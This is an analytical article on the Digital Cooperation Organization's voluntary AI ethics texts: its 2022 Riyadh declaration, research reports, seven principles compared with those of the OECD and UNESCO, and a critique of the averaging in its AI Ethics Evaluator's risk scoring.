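# The Digital Cooperation Organization's work on ethical AI

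## The organization, its first AI declaration and its research, 2020 to 2024

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body for the digital economy, based in Riyadh. It has 16 member states: Bahrain, Bangladesh, Cyprus, Djibouti, The Gambia, Ghana, Greece, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. Since 2022 it has published voluntary texts on the ethics of artificial intelligence, starting with a declaration and continuing with research reports, seven principles, a self-assessment questionnaire for AI developers and a guidebook for policymakers.

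### Founding, structure and mandate

Arab News, in *Global digital body DCO pledges during Riyadh summit to promote social prosperity* (2022), listed seven countries as founding the organization in 2020: Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Other accounts list five, leaving out Nigeria and Oman. The counts seem to differ because five governments launched the organization in November 2020, and Nigeria and Oman joined a few months later as founding members. Morocco, Djibouti, Rwanda and Cyprus had brought the total to 11 by September 2022, and the other five members joined after that.

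The DCO's membership is unusually mixed, with rich Gulf states, some of the world's poorer countries, and two EU members, Cyprus and Greece, which must apply the EU's binding AI Act whatever the DCO does.

Two organs matter for the AI work. The General Assembly, the yearly meeting of ministers, adopts declarations and endorses frameworks. Its fifth meeting produced the DCO's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026). The General Secretariat in Riyadh, which Deemah Al Yahya led as secretary general when the DCO took up AI in 2022, does the research and drafting. A declaration records what the ministers agreed, while the research reports include disclaimers that their findings do not necessarily represent anyone's official view.

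The DCO has an economic mandate, and describes its purpose as speeding up the growth of an inclusive and sustainable digital economy. Its announcement of the *Digital Economy Trends 2024 Report* listed AI as one of six trends, alongside cybersecurity and the green economy. Hassan Nasser, the organization's special envoy, gave a similar description at the UN's yearly meeting on internet policy, saying in the IGF's *Open Forum Cooperating for Digital Resilience and Prosperity* (2025) that the DCO works on digital enablers, digital business and digital society. So the DCO took up AI ethics as part of digital development policy, and its early texts reflect this.

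### Soft law, and the texts that came first

Soft law means commitments that states adopt without making them legally enforceable. Any effect it has is indirect, through officials who copy the wording into a national strategy or bill, or critics who remind a government of what it signed. It suits a body as mixed as the DCO because ministers can agree on a text without first settling whose law it should resemble, and usually without parliamentary ratification. However, outsiders can infer very little from a signature about what the government will do next.

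When the DCO's members adopted their first AI declaration in 2022, two non-binding texts on AI already existed. One was the OECD AI Principles, a recommendation that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability.

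The UNESCO Recommendation is the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency adopted in 2021. Its main themes are human dignity, inclusion, environmental sustainability and transparency.

Binding law on AI came later, in 2024, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention for signature and the EU adopted its AI Act.

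### The Riyadh AI declaration of 2022

On 13 September 2022, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, ministers from the DCO's member states held a roundtable and agreed to adopt the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration, or RAICA. All 11 members of the time signed: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. (It is a different text from the Riyadh Declaration on AI that the Saudi government announced in December 2024, as reported in MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024), and from the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World.)

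The declaration has seven pillars. Saudi Gazette's *DCO adopts Riyadh AI Declaration at the Global AI Summit* (2022) gives the fullest press summary, along with seven "action areas" for putting the pillars into practice. The table pairs each pillar with an action area, which is an inference from the roughly matching order of the two lists.

| Pillar | What the members undertook | Action area |
|---|---|---|
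| Close the digital divide | Spread AI expertise and literacy across genders, ethnic groups and incomes; serve marginalized communities; help countries finance digital infrastructure | Give everyone the resources for AI literacy |
| Empower underprivileged communities | Use growth to end poverty and hunger; bring AI to agriculture; widen access to education and healthcare | Work out with organizations how AI can advance human rights |
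| Promote digital development | Build sustainable cities and connectivity; fund national AI start-ups; retrain workers | Improve digital infrastructure |
| Ensure fairness and non-discrimination | Set safeguards against algorithms that discriminate by race, ethnicity, culture or religion; keep AI use within legal guidelines | Adopt comprehensive ethical guidelines for AI |
| Drive innovation | Encourage people, organizations and nations to use AI for human benefit, and give them the tools | Develop AI-supported initiatives on global challenges |
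| Combat climate change | Apply AI to conservation, green energy, clean water and waste | Use AI to reduce human impact on the climate |
| Cooperate internationally | Develop shared standards and regulations for ethical AI; collaborate on research | Set up multilateral collaboration to speed up access to AI |

Five of the seven pillars are about giving more people access to AI or increasing its benefits. Only the fairness pillar is clearly about restricting what AI systems do. The cooperation pillar is mixed, because shared regulations could restrain AI, but the action area next to it is about access. The summary presents human rights as something to advance with AI, and mentions that AI might infringe them only under discrimination. Neither privacy nor human oversight has its own pillar. The summary mentions no deadline, budget or duty to report.

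This reading relies on a press summary, which may leave things out, but the secretariat has also published its own reading. When the DCO (2025) released its seven principles, it included a chart tracing five familiar ideas back to the declaration's pillars. It linked fairness to every pillar, but described privacy as "partially implied through data handling requirements" and accountability as "implicit in monitoring and safeguard requirements". These notes suggest that the full declaration has some provisions on data and monitoring that the press did not report, which would make the count above slightly unfair to the declaration. Still, the DCO, which has the most reason to read the declaration generously, acknowledges that it covered two of the standard topics of AI ethics only by implication.

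The emphasis is defensible, because a government still laying cable may see the absence of AI as a bigger problem than a biased algorithm, and a declaration about limits would have offered it little. But AI can reach a country before its infrastructure is finished, since anyone with a phone can use a chatbot built abroad. The secretariat later made this point in the DCO's *Rights by Design* (2025), which called for early policies even in countries with little AI adoption because the technology was becoming so accessible.

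In the same report the DCO called the declaration "one of the first documents of its kind", a claim that needs qualification. The OECD text was three years older, the G20 had endorsed principles drawn from it in 2019, and the UNESCO text had come out the year before. The declaration was more novel in its signatories, a small group, mostly from the Middle East and Africa, that put access to the technology ahead of its risks.

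### The white paper on generative AI

For more than a year after the declaration, the secretariat published on other subjects. According to the DCO's online list of publications, *Reports and white papers*, its 2023 reports covered the metaverse, cross-border data flows and misinformation. The DCO then published *GenAI Reshaping the Digital Economy* (2024), a white paper on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The summary page, the DCO's *Generative AI (GenAI)* (2024), dates the paper to January 2024.

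Its lead authors were Syed Iftikhar H. Shah, the DCO's digital research director, and Sohail Iqbal, an associate professor at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad. They reviewed the literature and talked informally with industry experts. The paper concentrates on ChatGPT, and a disclaimer describes it as research in progress.

The white paper's most widely repeated figure came from the consultancy McKinsey, which had estimated that generative AI could yield $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year across about 63 business uses. Shah and Iqbal repeated that estimate. The DCO (2024) announced the paper that April under a headline about generative AI adding $4.4 trillion to the digital economy "by 2040". That figure is the top of McKinsey's range, and the white paper does not give the 2040 date.

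The ethical part is more useful. Shah and Iqbal discuss seven problems: inequality, bias in training data, copyright, privacy, job displacement, trust and transparency. The section on inequality is the least generic, and it starts with cost. By the estimates they cite, OpenAI used about 10,000 Nvidia processors to train ChatGPT and would need some 30,000 to keep it in service, while an earlier model cost $4 million a month to run. Few newcomers can pay that, so the business becomes concentrated in firms with rich partners. Companies that adopt the tools can get by with fewer workers, and more of the income goes to the owners. Disadvantaged groups also get less chance to try the tools and say what they need from them. This is probably the paper's most relevant argument for the DCO's poorer members.

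As an example of bias, the paper reproduces a test in which ChatGPT wrote performance feedback for people in various jobs. In the feedback, every kindergarten teacher was a woman and every construction worker was a man. On privacy, the paper cites the Italian government's demand that OpenAI stop exposing Italians' personal data from ChatGPT's training set.

The paper ends with 13 recommendations. Seven of them would spread the technology or build up the capacity to use it:

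- early adoption by businesses
- national generative AI strategies
- financial incentives
- digital literacy
- more research
- open-source models
- computing infrastructure that public bodies share

Another is for global cooperation, including a code of conduct. The remaining five are mostly about restraint: ethical guidelines, disclosure that a chatbot is a chatbot, technical standards and principles, commitments from AI companies to let outside experts test tools before release, and an independent authority in each country to monitor how the tools perform.

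That is a better balance than the declaration's, but the restraints are mild. Shah and Iqbal would have the authority examine chatbot responses and user complaints and "suggest remedial actions", but they give it no power to order any. Under the disclosure heading they mostly propose awareness campaigns, although elsewhere they advise businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a model. They also seem to prefer worldwide ethical guidelines to regional laws like the EU's AI Act.

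The paper is shaky as a technical guide. Shah and Iqbal describe a language model's answers as "stored predefined responses", then write in the next sentence that the model usually generates them through pattern recognition. The paper is more interesting for what it led to. They wanted an international working group to draw up principles for generative AI, and suggested eight topics. Transparency, accountability, fairness and human-centricity were all among the DCO's own principles a year later, but copyright was not.

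The DCO has listed one other report devoted to generative AI, *Youth Shaping the Future: Ethical Consideration for Gen AI in Higher Education*, from April 2025. Its *AI Adoption Playbook* (DCO, 2025), issued that February, covers AI in general and gives governments an outline for a national strategy, a model policy and a method for ranking projects.

### The research behind the principles

In 2024 the DCO started the DCO Ethical AI Governance initiative to give members common principles, a practical tool, and research to support both. It produced two reports, *Rights by Design* and the DCO's *Responsible AI Governance* (2025). The interviews for *Rights by Design* date from the autumn of 2024. The DCO's website dates both reports to October 2025, eight months after ministers adopted the principles that the research was supposed to inform, so outsiders had to wait to see how the evidence led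 to those principles.

Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, carried out the interviews for *Rights by Design*. Two of its staff, Chris Martin and Matthew Sharp, also spoke alongside DCO officials at a session on the principles and the planned tool, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI*. It is ordinary for a secretariat to hire consultants, but it means that some of what reads as the view of 16 governments went through a private firm first.

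**Rights by Design**

The DCO produced this report to find out where AI puts human rights at risk and how well members' existing policies deal with that. Its qualitative study compared laws and strategies across the membership and added interviews from two roundtables, one in Riyadh on 11 September 2024 with 21 respondents and one in Singapore on 30 October with 18. The respondents, who included regulators, other officials, companies and civil society groups, were most concerned about privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, ahead of work, education and health. Both roundtables took place alongside technology events, and Singapore is not a DCO member, so the 39 interviews can help to choose topics for a report but cannot show what the public in the member states worries about.

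The main argument is that human rights give AI policy a stable base. Technology changes faster than legislation, so a rule written for one kind of system soon becomes outdated, while a right to privacy or equal treatment still applies to new systems. Governments that start from rights can also guide companies before detailed regulation exists. The DCO distinguishes here between ethical AI, which concerns moral values, and responsible AI, which concerns the practical work of making systems safe and compliant with the law, though it concedes that people mostly use the two terms interchangeably.

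The DCO treats privacy most carefully, dividing it into several kinds, some of which go well beyond data protection. Facial recognition threatens physical privacy because it can track a person through a city. Algorithms that decide on loans or job offers threaten "decisional" privacy, the freedom to make one's own choices. Software that infers moods from messages threatens mental privacy, and software that maps a person's contacts can expose which groups they belong to. All of these threats involve personal data. AI can combine individually harmless-looking information into a detailed profile, so weak data protection undermines every other kind of privacy. The DCO therefore tells countries at an early stage of AI adoption to begin with a data protection law.

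On discrimination, the report finds that members lack concrete legal measures against bias in AI systems. On freedom of expression, the DCO warns that automated moderation can silence legitimate speech if it removes too much and leave people exposed to abuse if it removes too little. It adds that the right balance varies with culture, and it lists "culturally insensitive content" among the things to keep in check. This is the weakest point in a report about universal rights, because such a loose category could cover religious dissent or political satire, and a government that wanted to censor either could cite the report.

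The DCO describes its guidelines as a "soft law" approach, one part of a mix that governments should consider. Yet it mainly recommends national regulatory frameworks with mandatory human rights impact assessments, oversight bodies and consistent enforcement. It also recommends that members with more advanced rules set up grievance procedures for people harmed by AI. Because the guidelines are voluntary, each state has to write the binding rules itself.

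**Responsible AI Governance**

The second report starts from institutions. It was meant to survey AI governance among members and non-members and lay the groundwork for the self-assessment tool. The DCO used international readiness indexes, stakeholder interviews and a comparison of national policies, and found that members were at very different stages.

The paper divides the world's approaches to governing AI into two. Under soft governance, which it associates with Singapore and the United States, companies largely govern themselves by voluntary principles, and the state tries to encourage investment. Under prescriptive regulation, which it associates with the EU and China, the state sets requirements and enforces them. The paper mainly argues that the two are complementary, because countries that regulate strictly tend to turn principles from the softer approach into the reasoning behind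 their laws. If that is right, a country loses little by beginning with principles, because they can become law later.

The claim is plausible as history, since many of the ideas in the EU's AI Act had appeared in the EU's voluntary guidelines of 2019. It is less convincing as a forecast, because the EU had a legislature and a commission that wanted a law. Adopting principles does not create that political support, and a government can keep its principles voluntary for as long as it likes.

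The DCO says a country also needs a national AI body with a clear mandate, a national strategy, and data policies that cover privacy, cybersecurity and cross-border flows. It also lists support for start-ups and small firms, a voice for civil society and consumers in policymaking, workforce training, and a part in setting international standards. Most of the list would suit an economic development plan as well as an ethics program, which fits the organization's mandate.

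The DCO goes further on enforcement than the 2024 white paper did. It suggests that members could create an independent authority able to act against developers and deployers who ignore ethical guidelines, set up a procedure for reporting data breaches and cases of AI bias, and require technical standards inside organizations that provide or use AI. It also recommends quantitatively measuring whether members carry out their AI policies and what effect those policies have.

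## The seven principles of February 2025, compared with those of the OECD and UNESCO

### From six principles to seven

The DCO presented a draft with six principles at a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum on 15 December 2024. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Chris Martin of the consultancy Access Partnership said the first principle combined accountability with oversight, and the others covered transparency, fairness, privacy, the environment and human-centered design. His colleague Matthew Sharp said the team had distilled them from frameworks around the world. Participants had 15 minutes to apply the draft to invented cases, such as a system for screening job applications, and could send comments through a survey.

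Nine weeks later there were seven principles. The drafters had split "accountability and oversight" in two, making human oversight a principle of its own, together with human autonomy. The DCO doesn't explain the split in the final document. One group at the December session recommended keeping a human in the loop, but this advice is so common that it probably didn't decide the matter. The split still makes sense. In December, human involvement was one of a company's internal controls, alongside incident handling. In the final version, people who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions should also be able to intervene and reject its recommendations.

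### The status of the principles

Ministers and representatives of all 16 member states met at the Dead Sea in Jordan on 19 February 2025 for the fourth General Assembly. In paragraph 38 of their final declaration (DCO, 2025), they adopted the principles "as a reference to guide comprehensive frameworks" on the ethics of AI. They did not commit to writing the principles into law, applying them to their own ministries' systems or reporting on their use.

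At the same meeting, the ministers set up a committee, chaired by Kuwait, to oversee the implementation of a separate framework on online misinformation. They set up nothing similar for the AI principles, though they planned to assess the organization's joint initiatives in general when they met again in February 2026.

The principles also carry a disclaimer that the document is for general information only. The DCO accepts no liability for anything people do because of it and reserves the right to change it without notice. Unless expressly stated otherwise, the document's conclusions "do not necessarily represent the views of the DCO". The disclaimer is probably boilerplate from the organization's research reports, but it is strange on a text that ministers adopted.

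### What each principle requires

Most of the duties fall on "AI Entities", the DCO's term for the organizations and people in government or business that develop or deploy AI systems.

Under the accountability principle, an organization must name the people or teams responsible for a system at every stage, including for its results once it is running. It must also keep testing the system, build in enough redundancy that the system still works when a part fails, and assess how likely and how serious different risks are.

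Under the transparency principle, organizations must tell people when they are dealing with an AI and offer a human alternative "where appropriate". They should disclose what kinds of data the system uses, its purpose and its limits, while protecting trade secrets. People affected by a decision need an explanation clear enough for them to challenge it. For "black box" systems, whose inner workings humans cannot easily interpret, the DCO instead accepts quality assurance documents and explanations of the outcomes. Organizations must also take measures to ensure the "veracity" of what their systems generate or spread, which is difficult because chatbots still make false statements.

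The fairness principle requires organizations to check training data, algorithms and outputs for bias, carry out regular audits and modify systems that discriminate. This covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group. The DCO's examples of protected attributes are gender, nationality, race, age, disability, ethnic origin and cultural background. Because these are only examples, religion is not excluded, but the principles were supposed to build on the Riyadh AI declaration, which did mention religion, according to the press summary.

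The privacy principle takes its broad idea of privacy from *Rights by Design* and adds rules that resemble ordinary data protection law. Organizations must obtain explicit consent before they use "certain personal data", particularly data about health, beliefs or politics. They must collect only what the system needs, reconsider this when the purpose changes, and regularly assess privacy risks. The DCO also recommends technical protections, including differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide individual records. Other parts are less strict. People can opt out of data sets only "to the greatest extent possible", and the DCO says only that notifying authorities or the people affected by a serious data breach "may help mitigate potential harm".

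The sustainability principle is unusually practical. The DCO tells organizations to choose low-power hardware, move data centers to renewable energy, write more efficient algorithms and improve cooling. They should also measure and openly report their energy use and carbon emissions, and set reduction targets. The DCO does not specify a common method, so two companies could publish figures that can't be compared.

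Under the principle on human-centered development, organizations should assess how a system affects people and communities, use AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and start retraining where jobs change. They should also guard against psychological harms, such as growing dependence on AI services, and have ways to override, repair or decommission a harmful system.

Finally, the DCO says humans must always be able to overrule an AI system's decisions, and to correct, suspend or shut down a faulty system. It recognizes that an off switch is not enough, because people tend to trust automated advice even when it is wrong. It therefore wants clear rules for when a human must step in, and systems designed to encourage skepticism. It asks for special care in healthcare, the courts and the military.

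### The three texts side by side

The table matches the seven principles with the five in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in 2024, and the ten in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its members adopted in 2021.

| DCO | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability, including reliability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
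| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Part of the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Privacy, including cybersecurity | Part of the same principle on rights and democratic values | Right to privacy, and data protection |
| Sustainability and environmental impact | Part of inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability |
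| Human-centered development and social benefit | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate principle; human rights and dignity come first among its values |
| Human autonomy and oversight | Part of the principle on rights and democratic values | Human oversight and determination |
| No separate principle | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security |
| None | None | Proportionality and do no harm |
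| None | A recommendation to governments on skills | Awareness and literacy |
| None | A recommendation to governments on international cooperation | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration |

Six of the seven DCO Principles have a close counterpart at UNESCO, often with almost the same name. The drafters also seem to have read the latest OECD text, because their phrase about overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems closely follows wording that the OECD added in May 2024. The DCO version is a little weaker, because it calls for such mechanisms for systems that cause harm or behave in undesired ways, while the OECD calls for them for systems that "risk causing undue harm".

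The treatment of safety is a more important difference. The OECD asks directly that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety or security risk under normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The DCO divides safety among three principles, with reliability under accountability, cybersecurity under privacy, and protection from harm under human-centered development. These cover most of the subject but don't amount to the same general requirement. The DCO describes reliability as consistent and predictable performance, so a chatbot that gives correct instructions for making a poison every time would count as reliable. Under the privacy principle, the DCO mentions that hackers could put an AI system to malicious use, but the safeguards it lists are for personal data. It discusses misuse only in connection with particular problems, such as misinformation, hacking and manipulation.

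### What the seven principles leave out

The DCO's principles omit some of the other organizations' central ideas. The words "democracy" and "rule of law" appear only in an annex where the DCO summarizes other bodies' texts. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia adhered to the OECD text, including its democratic values, only four months later. Objections from the DCO's less democratic members might therefore explain part of the omission, but not all of it. The DCO also wants people to be able to challenge an AI system's decision but mentions no court or regulator that would hear the challenge, while UNESCO calls for an "effective remedy" against algorithmic discrimination.

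Freedom of expression is missing too. This is surprising, because the people interviewed for *Rights by Design* named it as one of their three main concerns, and the other two, privacy and non-discrimination, each became a principle. The OECD asks AI developers and operators to address misinformation while respecting freedom of expression. The DCO asks for action against misinformation without that condition, which a government could use to justify suppressing criticism.

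The DCO's principles use the word "proportional" twice, once about how prominently to disclose an AI and once about safeguards for personal data. UNESCO's much broader principle of proportionality requires anyone who chooses to use AI to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and has a rigorous scientific basis. Under that principle, a school that wanted software claiming to read pupils' emotions from their faces would first have to ask whether the software has any scientific basis, and might have to abandon the plan. Under the DCO's principles, the school would test the software for bias, tell the pupils about it, ask for consent and name someone responsible. The DCO's principles mostly cover how organizations build and run a system, and much less whether they should use one at all.

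UNESCO's proportionality principle also contains its best-known prohibition, that AI systems should not be used for social scoring (rating people on their general behavior and treating them accordingly) or mass surveillance. The DCO never mentions social scoring, and it mentions surveillance only once, to call for transparency in surveillance systems. The DCO's consent rule, read literally, might stop a city from running facial recognition on everyone who walks past a camera, but the rule covers only "certain" data, and the DCO adds that national law generally governs such matters.

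The prohibition's value is open to question. Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries that use AI for this kind of surveillance, often against minorities and dissidents, and they adopted the text anyway. Still, a critic of such a program can quote UNESCO's sentence to a government that accepted it, while the DCO Principles contain no equivalent sentence.

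The seven principles also leave out AI literacy, even though it was prominent in the Riyadh AI declaration. The DCO wants organizations to retrain workers and design systems that promote critical thinking, but it has no equivalent of UNESCO's principle that the public should learn enough about AI to make informed decisions about it.

### General-purpose AI and an old definition

The DCO also says very little about general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Generative AI appears only in the annex on other organizations' texts, and the phrase "advanced AI systems" appears only in a passage on climate modeling. The principles do not settle who is responsible when one firm's model fails inside another firm's product. They don't require developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and they don't deal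 with copyright in training data. The DCO's 2024 white paper had already recommended letting outside experts test tools before release and had suggested copyright as a subject for principles.

The DCO should not be judged too harshly for not naming general-purpose models, since the OECD's five principles do not name them either and UNESCO adopted its text a year before ChatGPT came out. But the OECD (2024) revised its text partly in response to these models, adding or strengthening provisions on safety, misuse, intellectual property and the integrity of information, and the DCO wrote its principles after that revision. The DCO's strongest provision for very capable systems is the one on human control, which would apply to any AI, but it does not specifically ask developers to test whether a shutdown would work.

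In the third annex, a collection of definitions of AI, the DCO quotes the OECD's 2019 definition, which the OECD had replaced in November 2023. Under the old definition, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The new one adds "content" to the list of outputs, which makes it clear that text and image generators count, and allows for objectives that nobody has explicitly stated. The DCO notes in the next annex that the OECD had updated its principles to include generative AI, so the use of the old definition looks like an oversight. The DCO never adopts a definition of its own, so the oversight has no direct legal effect, but each member state is left to decide which software the principles cover.

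### Whom the texts address, and what happens next

Ministers adopted the DCO Principles as policy guidance for governments, but nearly every "must" in them applies to AI Entities. These include ministries that run AI systems, so states do have duties as users of AI. As regulators, states have little to do beyond helping to balance transparency against trade secrets and data rights. The OECD adds five recommendations to governments, on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. UNESCO addresses its member states first, as users of AI and as lawmakers, and sets out 11 areas for policy action. On job losses, for example, the DCO expects AI developers and deployers to organize retraining, while the OECD and UNESCO also expect governments to support displaced workers, including through social protection.

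The UNESCO and OECD texts also have the support of more governments. UNESCO's 193 member states back its text. The OECD's had 47 adherents in May 2024, including the EU, and other governments have joined since. All three texts are soft law, but the OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment and expects that adherents "will do their best to implement them".

Adhering to the OECD text has some consequences. Within five years of a revision, and at least every ten years after that, an OECD committee must report to the organization's council on how the recommendation is working. The OECD (2024) produced such a report five years after the original adoption, and its conclusions led to the 2024 changes. The OECD also keeps a public database of national AI policies. According to the OECD's *AI principles* page, by May 2023 governments had reported more than 1,000 initiatives that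 follow the principles, across more than 70 jurisdictions. This number is weak evidence of influence, because governments report the policies themselves and might have adopted many of them anyway. But the database lets outsiders look up what a country has done.

Countries also have a practical reason to adhere to the OECD recommendation. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* explains that they must do so before joining the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments hosted at the OECD. In February 2026, the OECD issued guidance on how multinationals should identify and manage AI risks. This guidance is also voluntary, though AlgeriaTech reported that every OECD member, 17 partner governments and the EU had backed it.

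UNESCO has put more effort into country assessments. In its recommendation, UNESCO tells member states to monitor and evaluate their own policies, and it has developed two methods to help them, one for assessing a country's readiness for AI and one for assessing the ethical impact of a particular system. UNESCO (2025) told a UN panel that the readiness assessment was under way in more than 70 countries. The results it described are specific enough to act on. Chile's assessment found that ministries were struggling to coordinate on data quality and sharing. Senegal's found that farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked poorly in rural areas and in local languages. UNESCO was reporting on its own program, and the assessment doesn't oblige a government to do anything, but it does provide a list of problems and recommendations.

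The ministers attached nothing like this to the DCO Principles. The DCO's tool based on them, the AI Ethics Evaluator, assesses individual AI systems and cannot show whether a government has acted on the principles. The secretariat seems to have noticed this gap, since its *Responsible AI Governance* recommends measuring whether members carry out their AI policies.

### Flexibility and the word "must"

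The DCO argues that its principles should be flexible because its members have different legal traditions, priorities and budgets. A detailed code that suited Greece, with its EU obligations, might be useless to a country with no data protection authority. On its web page about the principles, the DCO promises consistent ethical standards with "flexibility for localized implementation", and in the document it describes the principles as a roadmap that is "not intended to be restrictive". It also argues that countries with strict rules and those with permissive ones already share basic principles. If so, agreeing on these first could make their later laws more compatible and help companies work across borders.

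The obvious objection to the word "must" is that nobody enforces it. The DCO tells AI Entities dozens of times that they must do something, but a company that ignores all of it breaks no DCO rule and faces no penalty. The strong wording could even do harm if people wrongly assume it protects them.

Legally, the objection applies equally to the OECD and UNESCO texts. Unenforced principles can still help an official who needs a first draft. A regulator could copy the requirements on notice, named responsibility and data protection assessments into a law or a public contract with little rewriting. Passages qualified by "where appropriate" or "to the greatest extent possible" would need more rewriting.

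The DCO's limited follow-up is harder to defend, because the case for flexibility doesn't explain it. Kuwait and Rwanda could apply the fairness principle in completely different ways and still each publish a page a year on what they had done. The ministers could have asked for that in February 2025 without making any of the principles binding.

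## The self-assessment tool, the Kuwait Declaration and the Guidebook, 2025 and 2026

After the ministers adopted the principles, the secretariat produced three aids for applying them: a questionnaire for organizations that build or use AI, a toolkit for national planning, and a guidebook for the officials who write laws and policies.

### How the AI Ethics Evaluator works

The AI Ethics Evaluator is an online questionnaire that an organization uses to score the ethical and human rights risks of one of its AI systems. The DCO launched it in July 2025 at the AI for Good Summit in Geneva, according to Cyprus Mail's *DCO unveils AI-REAL Toolkit at G20 to advance responsible AI adoption* (2025). Its main features were in place by December 2024, when Matthew Sharp of Access Partnership previewed them at the session that Digital Watch covered. The DCO's user guide, *Responsible and Ethical AI*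 (2025), explains the scoring.

Users register and choose whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. Developers create, train and supply AI systems, while deployers use them in their work. For example, a company that builds diagnostic software is a developer, and a hospital that buys it is a deployer. In the tool, the DCO counts providers of general-purpose models as developers, which it hadn't made clear in the principles.

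Users then name their country and describe the system using drop-down menus. These cover the type of technology, the data, the field of use and how far the system's effects reach, from direct users to society as a whole.

The questionnaire comes next, with different questions for developers and deployers. It covers six categories of risk that the DCO derived from the seven principles.

| Risk category | Principle behind it | Typical concern |
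|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | Accountability; human autonomy and oversight | Nobody verifies critical decisions or responds to failures |
| Transparency and explanation | Transparency and explainability | People can't understand or challenge a result |
| Discrimination and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination | The system works worse for some groups |
| Privacy and data protection | Privacy | Weak security, or more data than the system needs |
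| Environment and resources | Sustainability and environmental impact | Excessive energy use |
| Human welfare and social harm | Human-centered development and social benefit | People lose skills, or the system doesn't meet their needs |

The DCO merged accountability with human oversight to simplify the questionnaire and because organizations measure the two in similar ways. The merger restores the grouping used in the draft principles of December 2024.

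The answers produce a severity score from 1 (minimal) to 5 (critical) and a likelihood score from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). In one sample question, users pick the most sensitive kind of decision their system makes. The five options range from basic data processing to decisions that affect fundamental rights, so they presumably correspond to scores of 1 to 5. Users can also mark a question as not applicable, though the DCO doesn't explain how this affects the score.

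For each category, the software multiplies the average severity score by the average likelihood score, giving a result between 1 and 25. In the guide's first example, a privacy risk has a severity of 4 because the impact would be high, and a likelihood of 3 because the system has some security measures but remains vulnerable. The score is 4 × 3 = 12, which is high. In the second example, a human oversight risk has a severity of 2 because the impact would be minor, and a likelihood of 3 because there are occasional gaps. The score is 2 × 3 = 6, which is medium.

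The bands also determine how soon an organization should repeat the exercise:

| Band | Score | Full reassessment | Quick review | After a significant change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Exactly 1 or 2 | Every 18 months | Every 6 months | Within 2 months |
| Medium | Above 2, up to 9 | Every 12 months | Every 4 months | Within 1 month |
| High | Above 9, up to 25 | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Immediately |

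The DCO advises reassessing sooner after an incident or a change in the law, and more often early in a deployment.

At the end, users see their six scores on a radar chart and can download a report with recommendations on system design, testing, data management, day-to-day controls, documentation and later improvements. At low risk, the DCO mostly recommends verifying and maintaining existing controls. At medium risk, it recommends further controls and monitoring, and at high risk, comprehensive controls under rigorous oversight. The developer of a recruitment system, for instance, might receive advice to test for bias and let applicants appeal against automated screening.

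The DCO gives developers and deployers different advice on the same problem. On fairness, it tells developers to build bias detection into the system, and tells deployers to configure it and run regular checks. This is a sensible division of labor, but deployers can't turn on bias detection if the developer didn't build it.

### Problems with the scoring

The DCO scores the six categories separately because "excellence in one area cannot compensate for deficiencies in another". Within a category, however, averaging lets high scores offset low ones.

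Suppose the privacy category had five questions, and a hospital gave four of the risks a 1 for both severity and likelihood, but gave the fifth, that the system will leak patients' records, a 5 for both. The average severity would be (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.8, and so would the average likelihood. The category would therefore score 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, near the bottom of the medium band, although the leak on its own would score 25, the maximum. With two such risks, the category would score 2.6 × 2.6 = 6.76, which is still medium. It would become high only with three (3.4 × 3.4 = 11.56).

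Averaging before multiplying also discards the link between each risk's severity and its likelihood. In a category with two questions, one company might have a catastrophic risk that is almost certain (severity 5, likelihood 5) and a trivial one that is rare (severity 1, likelihood 1). Another might have a catastrophic risk that is rare (severity 5, likelihood 1) and a trivial one that is almost certain (severity 1, likelihood 5). Both average 3 for severity and 3 for likelihood, so both score 9, or medium, even though only the first company has an emergency.

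Averaging has some merit, since without it one overcautious answer could push a whole category into the high band. The person who entered the 5s also already knows about the problem. But a manager who sees only the chart may not, and the medium rating brings lighter recommendations and a longer wait before the next full assessment. The DCO could fix most of this by showing the highest individual risk next to each average.

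A smaller flaw is that the low band covers scores of "exactly 1 or 2", while averaging often produces fractions. If the hospital answered 2 and 2 to one of its five questions and 1 to everything else, both averages would be 1.2 and the score would be 1.44, which falls in no band. The software probably counts anything up to 2 as low, which would make this only a drafting error. The band is also very narrow, since averages of 1.5 already give 2.25, a medium score. The method is therefore strict about small imperfections, even though it is lenient about a single terrible flaw.

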